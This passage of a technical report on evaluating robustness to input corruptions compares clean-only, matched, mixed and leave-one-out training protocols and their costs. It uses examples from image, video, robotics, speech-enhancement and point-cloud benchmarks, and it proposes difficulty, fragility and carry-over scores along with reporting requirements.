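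In robotics, testing takes a lot of work because each test example is a full attempt at a task. RoboTwin 2.0 requires 50 × 100 × 2 = 10,000 simulated trials per policy under either protocol. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark with both simulated and real robots. The real-robot part has 18 tasks with ten trials each. Someone arranges the objects to match a stored image before each trial, and three evaluators independently score the recording afterward. Testing ten policies took 1,800 trials and 5,400 scores.

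### Making the training set

When software can add a corruption to existing data, mixed training needs processor time but no new recordings. The processor time depends on whether each pass through the data uses newly generated corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues trained their networks on about 250,000 images, roughly a fifth of ImageNet. Generating new corruptions in each of 100 passes would require about 25 million corrupted images per network.

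Geirhos and colleagues left out three distortions that were too slow to generate for training on ImageNet. These "eidolons" scramble the local structure of an image. The researchers could still use them to test people and already trained networks. A corruption can therefore be practical in a clean-only benchmark but too slow for mixed training. Distorting each image once and reusing the copy would cut the work to about a hundredth, but the network might memorise the noise.

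Simulated demonstrations take more work to set up. RoboTwin 2.0 needs 2,500 demonstrations for clean-only training and 27,500 for the usual mixed training. To build the randomised scenes, Chen and colleagues generated 20,000 surface textures and kept 11,000 after human filtering. They also assembled 731 objects and annotated each with points for grasping and placing.

The randomised test needs these scenes too, so a team running a clean-only benchmark still has to build them. Mixed training mostly adds the computation for 25,000 more demonstrations. The scripted demonstrator succeeds in 78.8% of attempts on average with the benchmark's standard robot, and at that rate it would need at least 32,000 attempts. Teams can also share the demonstrations they generate. Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 ready-made RoboTwin demonstrations, totalling 79.6 GB.

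Each real demonstration takes human time to record. For RoboDojo, four operators recorded 1,800 demonstrations, using a second set of arms to steer the robots. The recordings last 17.91 hours in total, or about 36 seconds each, and the team inspected every one by hand. At that length, 2,500 demonstrations would take 25 hours to record and 27,500 would take 274 hours, not counting the time to reset the scene.

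Teams cannot control some conditions, such as dense fog. Bijelic and colleagues could record enough of it for testing but not for training.

### Training the models

Clean-only training takes one run per model, however many corruptions the test includes. Leave-one-out training with K corruptions takes K runs per model, and computing the overlapping score for every pair of corruptions takes K + 1 runs.

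In their traffic-sign study, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues repeated each training method five times. The five classifiers trained on clear pictures could be tested in both snow and rain. Training with random generated weather took 20 runs, five for each combination of two weather types and two severities.

Each of those runs also took longer. The classifier trained on a corrupted copy of every picture as well as the original, so it processed twice as many images. Generating the copies took additional time:

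| Training method | Extra work for each batch of pictures |
|---|---|
| Clear pictures only | None |
| Random generated weather | One random version of each picture |
| Hardest of ten | Ten random versions of each picture |
| Step-by-step search | Ten search steps for each picture |

The measured training times followed the order of the table, with the search slowest. Adversarial training, which takes ten steps to find a harmful change to the pixels, was faster than generating a single random version of the weather. This is probably because the classifier has only four layers, so most of the computation happens in the generative model. The number of steps is therefore not enough to compare training times. All the classifiers take the same amount of computation to test.

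Mixed training also has settings to tune. In the 2018 version of their paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich tried to make ResNet-50 more robust by training it to give the same answers on clean and noisy copies of an image. They tried three noise strengths with three weights for the noisy copies, and all nine resulting networks had a higher mean corruption error than the original.

Mixed training does not always need more runs, though. On RoboTwin 2.0, Chen and colleagues trained separate policies on clean demonstrations, which took 50 runs per model. The shared policies common in mixed training take one run per model, but either protocol could use separate or shared policies.

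### Who can retrain a model

A researcher can test a released model on perturbed inputs just by running it and reading its answers. Li and colleagues tested 58 image models on LAION-C this way, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller selection of images. They could not have retrained GPT-4o with and without mosaics, because only its developer has the training data and original code.

Clean-only testing is often the only option for outsiders who study large models. It is clean-only in a weak sense, since they usually can't check whether the pretraining data included corrupted examples.

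If the developer releases the weights, outsiders can continue training the model on corrupted examples. This takes much less compute than training from scratch and can show whether the model is able to learn a perturbation. But it can't show how the model would have performed if its original training had included corrupted examples, and the result also depends on the training settings the outsiders choose.

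Jiang and colleagues think an ideal comparison would include retraining every robot policy on shared demonstrations, but they consider this too expensive. Even testing existing policies was difficult, because reproducing a published result requires both the weights and the evaluation script, and most teams do not release both. As a result, some of Jiang and colleagues' checks cover only a few policies.

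The RoboDojo team, which comes from 18 universities, retrained 30 policies on one shared set of 3,500 simulated demonstrations, training most of the policies three times. It first had to build common software for training and running all 30. For the real robots, it tested only ten policies and trained each once per type of robot. A large collaboration can retrain policies at this scale, but a small laboratory would struggle to.

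### Making a mixed comparison fair

An organiser who wants to compare models rather than their training data needs to provide a shared corrupted training set, fix the budgets and require teams to disclose any other data they used.

In a 2026 competition described in GigaAI's *RoboTwin Track Guide*, the organiser supplies 50 clean and 500 cluttered demonstrations per task for ten tasks, by the guide's count. Models may have at most two billion parameters, and teams get three rounds of evaluation. But the guide includes no limit on training time and no rule on pretraining data, so a team with more processors, or with a model already trained on similar scenes, could still have an advantage.

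The number of evaluations is also part of the budget. The competition counts each team's best round, so luck as well as skill affects the result. Jiang and colleagues measured a similar effect on LIBERO by saving several versions of their simple policy during training. Choosing the version with the best test score gave an average success rate of 97.6%, compared with 95.1% for the final version.

A fixed training budget is harder to define. Chen and colleagues gave RDT 10,000 steps per task and Pi0 30,000, and an equal number might have favoured one of them. The definition also affects comparisons between the protocols. The mixed-trained policy has 27,500 demonstrations instead of 2,500, so it gets 11 times as many updates if the number of passes over the data is fixed. If the number of updates is fixed, it trains on each clean demonstration only one-eleventh as often. Organisers should at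 least report which definition they used.

RoboDojo has stricter disclosure rules. A result counts as verified only if the team releases the trained model, the training code and the settings, and the organisers run the test themselves. Teams can use the benchmark privately without releasing anything. Disclosing pretraining data is just as necessary for a clean-only leaderboard.

### Keeping the benchmark valid

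A clean-only benchmark becomes less useful as its perturbations grow common in training data, as has happened with ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues needed several rounds of work to design a replacement. They started with a varied pool of distortions, found that current models performed well on the simpler ones, and settled on the six in LAION-C. These may also have to be replaced if similar images become common online.

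Matched training does not have this problem, since the models are meant to train on the perturbations. The organiser only has to keep the individual test examples out of training and prevent teams from tuning their models to them. RoboDojo publishes its main test scenes so that anyone can reproduce a result, and also checks each submitted model on hidden scenes. A held-out mixed test must protect its test examples too, and its held-out perturbations can become familiar, as they can in a clean-only benchmark.

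Both protocols need software maintenance. The faulty success check for RoboTwin's laptop task, for example, affects a policy's score whatever data it trained on.

### A worked budget

Suppose a benchmark compares ten image classifiers on eight corruptions at five severities. Each trained model needs one clean test and 8 × 5 = 40 corrupted ones, so ten models need 410 evaluations. A model trained on a single corruption, or on all but one, only needs testing on clean images and on that corruption at each severity, which takes six evaluations.

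| Protocol | Training runs | Test evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-only, released models | 0 | 410 |
| Clean-only, newly trained models | 10 | 410 |
| Mixed, all eight corruptions together | 10 | 410 |
| Matched, one corruption at a time | 80 | 480 |
| Leave-one-out | 80 | 480 |

To measure carry-over, as defined earlier, for every model and corruption, the organiser needs the clean-only, matched and leave-one-out runs, a total of 10 + 80 + 80 = 170 training runs and 1,370 evaluations. Using the models trained on all eight corruptions as the reference instead, as Mu and Gilmer did with their corrupted digits, would reduce the total to 100 runs and 1,300 evaluations. Repeating every run with three random seeds would triple these numbers.

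Assuming 100,000 training images, 100 training passes, and 10,000 images per test evaluation, one training run takes as much computation as 30 million predictions, while all 410 evaluations take the equivalent of 4.1 million. Testing makes up about 1% of the computation for newly trained clean-only models and all of it for released models. Leave-one-out training takes about eight times as much computation as clean-only training, not counting the time to generate corruptions. Pairing each clean image with a corrupted copy, as in the traffic-sign study, roughly doubles the computation for the mixed runs.

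With real robots, testing would be a much larger share of the cost. At ten trials per evaluation, the 410 evaluations would require someone to reset the scene 4,100 times, even if all ten policies were already trained.

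## Designs that combine the two protocols

The two protocols are most useful when one study runs both with the same architecture, clean data and test set. Researchers can then tell how much of a low score comes from the perturbation itself and how much from the model not having been trained on it.

### The train-by-test table

The most complete design trains a separate model on each perturbation and tests every model on all the perturbations. Yi and colleagues did this for their 12 video corruptions. The table below shows part of their results as accuracy in per cent, with training sets in rows and test sets in columns.

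| Trained on | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Bit errors | Packet loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean video | 78.9 | 39.0 | 54.0 | 67.3 | 72.0 |
| Fog | 41.6 | 55.7 | 52.5 | 35.3 | 36.6 |
| Contrast | 49.6 | 38.9 | 67.1 | 41.5 | 42.8 |
| Bit errors | 77.8 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 |
| Packet loss | 77.3 | 36.9 | 52.0 | 71.7 | 73.0 |

The clean row contains the results of the clean-only protocol. The diagonal contains the matched scores, such as 55.7% for fog, except for the top left cell, which is ordinary clean accuracy. The clean column shows how much each kind of training reduces accuracy on clean video. The other cells are held-out scores, which measure how well training on one corruption carries over to another.

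Comparisons down a column are the safest because the test stays the same. The clean-trained network scores 39.0% in fog and 72.0% with packet loss, but fog may hide more of the scene, so the gap doesn't show that the network is less prepared for fog. Down the fog column, training on fog adds 16.7 points, while training on low contrast adds nothing. Training on fog doesn't help with low contrast either, even though Yin and colleagues showed that both corruptions mostly affect the low frequencies of an image.

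The diagonal cell is usually the highest in its column, but in the full table, three of the 12 corruptions have a higher score after training on a different corruption. The same can happen when the rows and columns are severities of a single corruption. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) varied the noise level in training and testing on a simple two-dimensional dataset. The model trained at a noise level of 0.007 was the most accurate at lower test levels and even on clean data. A matched score therefore estimates what a model can achieve on a perturbation, but training on a different corruption or severity may give a higher score.

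### Three scores for one perturbation

A full table takes many training runs, but three scores from one column already separate difficulty from fragility. For a perturbation u, let C be the score after clean-only training, L the score after training on other perturbations, and M the matched score. In the notation used earlier, C = S(∅, {u}), L = S(T, {u}) with u absent from T, and M = S({u}, {u}). If A is the accuracy of the clean-trained model on clean data, the loss caused by the perturbation splits into two parts:

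A − C = (A − M) + (M − C).

The first part, A − M, is the loss that remains after training on the perturbation, so it measures difficulty. The second, M − C, is the loss that this training removes, so it measures fragility.

Suppose A = 90, C = 40, L = 52 and M = 80. The clean-trained model loses 50 points under the perturbation, of which 10 are due to difficulty and 40 to fragility. Training on other perturbations recovers 12 of those 40 points, so the carry-over is 12/40 = 0.3.

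The table compares this with a second invented perturbation that has the same C and L but a much lower M.

| Perturbation | C | L | M | Difficulty, A − M | Fragility, M − C | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 52 | 80 | 10 | 40 | 0.3 |
| Second | 40 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 15 | 0.8 |

Without M, the two cases look identical. A better training method could greatly improve robustness to the first perturbation. For the second, training on other perturbations already works almost as well as training on the perturbation itself. Fixing most of the remaining errors would require a better architecture or more data, and some may be unavoidable.

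In an early comparison of this kind, Geirhos and colleagues plotted the accuracy of a clean-trained network, a specialist and an "All-Distortions" network on each distortion. For uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, the All-Distortions network was trained without the tested noise, so its score is L. For the other distortions, its training data included the tested distortion along with others, so its score is a matched one.

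### When the ratio misleads

The carry-over is unreliable when M is close to C, because its denominator, M − C, is then very small. In the video experiment, changing the frame rate hardly affected the clean-trained network, which scored 76.8%, compared with 77.2% after matched training. Training on one of the video compression settings gave 77.3%, a carry-over of 1.25. Training on rain gave 72.3%, a carry-over of about −11, which exaggerates a loss of 4.5 points relative to clean training. If each score has a standard error of s, M − C has a standard error of about 1.4s, so the ratio means little unless M − C is several times larger than that.

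A badly trained matched model makes M too low and the carry-over too high. In the video table, training on bit errors has a carry-over of 3.1 to packet loss, which would mean that it helps with packet loss about three times as much as training on packet loss itself. That seems implausible, and the matched network probably performed worse than it could have. Laugros and colleagues therefore require every model used for their overlapping score to have converged on its training set, and they checked this in all their experiments.

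M can also be too low because the training data contained no clean examples. The fog-trained network did so badly on clear video that it probably hadn't reached the best possible accuracy in fog either, so difficulty probably accounts for less of the loss than the 23 points given by A − M. Models for L and M should be trained with the same share of clean data, number of examples and number of updates.

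One way to reduce the risk of a poor reference is to train several and use the best. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, did this for adversarial perturbations. For each attack, they trained models against several strengths of it and recorded the best accuracy at each test strength. A new model's score for the attack is

UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best reference accuracies at those strengths).

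The reference accuracies are published, so other researchers can compute the score with six tests per attack and no adversarial training. The reference models all use one architecture, which keeps scores comparable, but a model with a better architecture could score above 100.

Unlike the carry-over, this score doesn't subtract C. In the worked example above, the model trained on other perturbations would score 100 × 52/80 = 65 and the clean-trained model would score 50, so a score of 50 would not mean that a model had learned half of what it could.

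Kang and colleagues also found that the scores for seen and unseen attacks can move in opposite directions. They trained models against an attack that changes each pixel by a limited amount. Raising the limit used in training from 4 to 16 increased the score on that attack from 72.1 to 89.1, but lowered the average score on six other attacks from 42.3 to 37.5.

### A reference model for speech enhancement

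In *Assessing the Generalization Gap of Learning-Based Speech Enhancement Systems*, Gonzalez, Alstrøm and May (2023) built their evaluation around matched reference models. Speech enhancement systems remove noise and echo from recordings, and researchers usually test whether they generalise by using a new database of voices or noises. But steady background noise is easier to remove than noise that fluctuates like speech, so a system's score can rise or fall on a new database just because the task is easier or harder.

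The experiments used five databases each of speech, noise and room acoustics. Training and test conditions match if they use the same databases in all three categories. Even then, the training and test data never share a sentence, a segment of noise or a room measurement. In a single, double or triple mismatch, the test uses different databases from training in one, two or all three categories. In this report's terms, new noises and rooms are unseen perturbations, and new voices are new clean content.

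For each test condition, they trained a second model with the same architecture on the databases used in the test. The generalisation gap is

G = 100 × average over folds of (E − E_ref)/E_ref,

where E is the score of the evaluated model, E_ref is the score of the reference model on the same test, and a fold is one way of dividing the databases between training and testing. E is always an improvement over the unprocessed recording, in speech quality, intelligibility or signal-to-noise ratio. A gap of −50% means that the system delivers half the improvement it could have delivered after training on the test condition, and a gap of zero means perfect generalisation.

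The evaluated systems were trained on either one database per category or four, with five folds for each. Every training set contained 30 hours of data, so only the variety changed. Each architecture required 40 trained models, because each of the five folds has 2³ = 8 training conditions, with each of the three categories using either one particular database or the other four. Many of the models served both as an evaluated system and as a reference for another. For example, when a system trained on one database per category is tested with a mismatch in all three categories, its reference is the model trained on the other four databases in each.

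The study compared a simple feedforward network with three more recent systems: Conv-TasNet, DCCRN and MANNER. The table shows the average improvement in signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels.

| System | One database: matched | One database: triple mismatch | Four databases: matched | Four databases: triple mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 6.30 | 3.78 | 5.47 | 5.19 |
| Conv-TasNet | 9.24 | 3.09 | 8.50 | 6.24 |
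| DCCRN | 7.84 | 3.50 | 7.24 | 6.09 |
| MANNER | 7.60 | 3.29 | 7.06 | 6.18 |

After training on one database per category, Conv-TasNet is the best system in matched conditions and the worst in a triple mismatch, while the feedforward network is last in matched conditions and first in the mismatch. The feedforward network is also best for intelligibility in this mismatch, though MANNER is best for speech quality. Conv-TasNet's intelligibility gap is −98%, so it provides almost none of the benefit it could have. After training on four databases per category, the feedforward network is last again on all three measures. A researcher with only one training database per category could therefore reasonably conclude that the field had made no real progress. Training on four would show that the newer systems are better but need more varied data.

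Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the feedforward network is harder to overfit because it is small and can only turn frequency bands down. The newer systems model their training data more closely, which helps only if the test data are similar.

Performance fell most on new speech. With one training database per category, Conv-TasNet's intelligibility gap was −68% for new speech and −17% for new rooms. New noise had much less effect after training on four noise databases, with a gap in signal-to-noise improvement of at most 5% for all three newer systems. Studies that vary only the noise could miss these systems' largest weakness.

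Comparison with the reference models also showed that the feedforward network trained on four databases generalized worse to triple mismatches than to double ones, even though its average improvement was higher (5.19 dB versus 4.88 dB). Its gap to the reference models grew from −13% to −17%, so the higher improvement came from an easier test.

However, the gap can't replace the scores. In the last column of the table, the feedforward network has the smallest gap in signal-to-noise improvement, at −17%, but also the lowest improvement. Like the relative mCE, the gap favours systems that perform poorly to begin with, because their performance has less room to fall.

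Another limitation, which Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge, is that with only five databases, a system trained on four is compared with a reference trained on one. The reference is a specialist, so some gap would remain even if the system generalised perfectly. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated from the matched scores. Training on four databases instead of one lowers the matched score by 13% for the feedforward network and 8% for Conv-TasNet, while their gaps in a triple mismatch are −17% and −32%. Most of the feedforward network's gap may therefore come from having to cover more conditions, but most of Conv-TasNet's probably reflects poor generalisation.

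They considered training the reference on both the evaluated system's databases and the test databases, but decided against it because the two models' training data would become more similar as the number of training databases grew, which alone would shrink the gap.

*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world changes such as new hospitals or regions, uses this kind of mixed reference for several of its datasets. A reference trained only on the test condition needs as much labelled data from that condition as the evaluated model had from its own, and none of the datasets had enough. So the developers replaced some of the ordinary training examples with examples from the test condition, keeping the total about the same. A wheat-head detector trained on European fields scored 49.6% in North America, compared with 63.3% after training on a mixture. The mixed reference may be slightly too weak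 because it has to handle both conditions, so the 13.7-point gap is probably a cautious estimate of the loss.

### Leaving out one perturbation or a whole family

Leave-one-out training gives a value of L for every perturbation, but each value comes from a different model. Yin and colleagues therefore did not average their leave-one-out results or compare them with the results of single models.

Their results also show why leaving out one noise but keeping its close relatives is a weak test. The table shows accuracy in per cent on small corrupted photographs.

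| Test corruption | Clean training | Gaussian noise only | All other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 94.5 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 94.1 |

Speckle noise and impulse noise stayed in the training set when shot noise was left out. The resulting 93.4% is weak evidence of general robustness, because training on Gaussian noise alone gives 92.3%. The network mainly needed training on a similar noise. The large gain on Gaussian blur is weak evidence too, because defocus blur and other blurs stayed in the training set.

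*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) has a similar problem. The study trained on 12 corruptions from the blur, weather and digital families, and its unfamiliar corruptions (Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation) came from the same three families. The noise family, which the study left out entirely, would have been a harder test.

In a leave-one-family-out design, each training run leaves out a whole family of corruptions, such as all the noises or all the blurs. This is a stronger test than leaving out one corruption at a time, and for ImageNet-C's four families it takes four training runs per model instead of 15. The families should reflect measured similarity, not just names, since pixelation and JPEG compression overlap with noise and blur.

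A study can also leave out progressively more types and measure how quickly the score falls. *PAIR* (2026), which presents a reward model for language agents, trains part of the model on clean and contaminated records of an agent's work, with four types of contamination. The score is the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Leaving out one type lowered the score on that type by at most 0.025 compared with training on all four, and leaving out two lowered it by at most 0.032. Two of the test sets had only 22 and 10 negative examples. The comparison gives L and M but not C, so it shows that leaving types out lowered the score only slightly, but it doesn't show how much training on the other types helped.

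Asgari Taghanaki, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *RobustPointSet*, provide the opposite pair, C and L. Their benchmark uses point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space, and has the original test set and six altered versions: added noise, a missing part, occlusion, very few points, rotation and a small shift. They trained 11 models on the original objects only, then on all versions except the one being tested. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, with averages that include the original test set.

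| Model | Average, clean-only | Average, leave-one-out | Noise, clean-only | Noise, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 62.0 | 62.9 | 74.7 | 72.6 |
| DGCNN | 61.3 | 60.7 | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| DensePoint | 59.4 | 55.3 | 53.3 | 42.4 |
| PointConv | 50.5 | 58.3 | 20.7 | 66.2 |
| PointNet++ (multi-scale) | 46.6 | 58.6 | 5.7 | 50.9 |

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues conclude that training on other transformations has very little effect on performance on unseen ones. The average changed little for many models, but PointConv and PointNet++ each gained about 45 points on noise, while DensePoint lost 11. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between the averages under the two protocols is 0.64, so the choice of protocol also affects the ranking here. Leave-one-out training used six times as many examples as clean-only training, which may account for some of the gains.

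Without matched scores, we can't calculate how much of the achievable gain these models obtained. Results from other models can sometimes help explain low scores. Nine of the models scored below 15% on rotated objects under both protocols, but SPHnet, which is designed to be insensitive to rotation, scored 79%. Rotated objects are therefore still recognisable, and the nine models scored low because they are fragile.

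### Leaderboards with two tracks

A leaderboard can collect both kinds of score by running a clean-only track and a mixed track on the same test. Robotics teams already do this informally on RoboTwin 2.0. For mixed training, some reports, such as *EWAM*, highlight an average over clean and randomised scenes, but a reader calculating M − C should use the score for randomised scenes alone.

Each team should enter the same architecture, with the same pretraining and settings, in both tracks, and change only the demonstrations used in the last stage of training. If a team tunes a separate model for each track, the difference between its scores no longer measures the effect of the training data.

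Two tracks provide C and an approximation of M. A third track could provide L by leaving one kind of variation out of the training scenes. On RoboTwin 2.0, a policy could train with random backgrounds, lighting and table heights, and encounter clutter only in the test. Leaving out each of the four kinds of variation in turn would take four more training runs per policy.

### What a report must state

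To know what a robustness score measures, a reader needs at least the following information:

- All training data, including pretraining, with amounts. The 10,000 hours of first-person video that Huang and colleagues added before the final training raised their policy's success rate by 11.5 points, and 2,000 hours of robot demonstrations helped almost as much. A report that described only the last stage would hide this difference.
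- The augmentations, with their strengths and the share of examples they changed. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used none in either of their experiments and encourage others to do the same, which makes scores easier to compare but probably lower than a practical system would achieve.
- The validation perturbations and how the team chose them. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, found that the preferred robustness method depended partly on the validation data, so two careful teams could recommend different methods. *WILDS* tunes models on a change that is similar to the one in the test but distinct from it, such as photographs from a separate set of wildlife cameras.
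- The severities in both training and testing, in units that others can reproduce. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026), a benchmark for point clouds, sets the severity of occlusion by the distance of a virtual camera and gives all five distances as multiples of the object's size. Kang and colleagues use their matched models to choose the range. It starts where these models are still about as accurate as on clean images and ends where their accuracy falls below 25% or the images confuse people.
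- The number of training runs and test examples, with the spread of the results. On the *WILDS* dataset of images from different hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital averaged 70.3% with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs, so a five-point difference between two single runs would mean very little. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* used pilot tests to calculate how many objects each comparison needed, and fixed its hypotheses in advance. This also lets it distinguish comparisons with no meaningful difference from those with too little data, and it reports one comparison as inconclusive.
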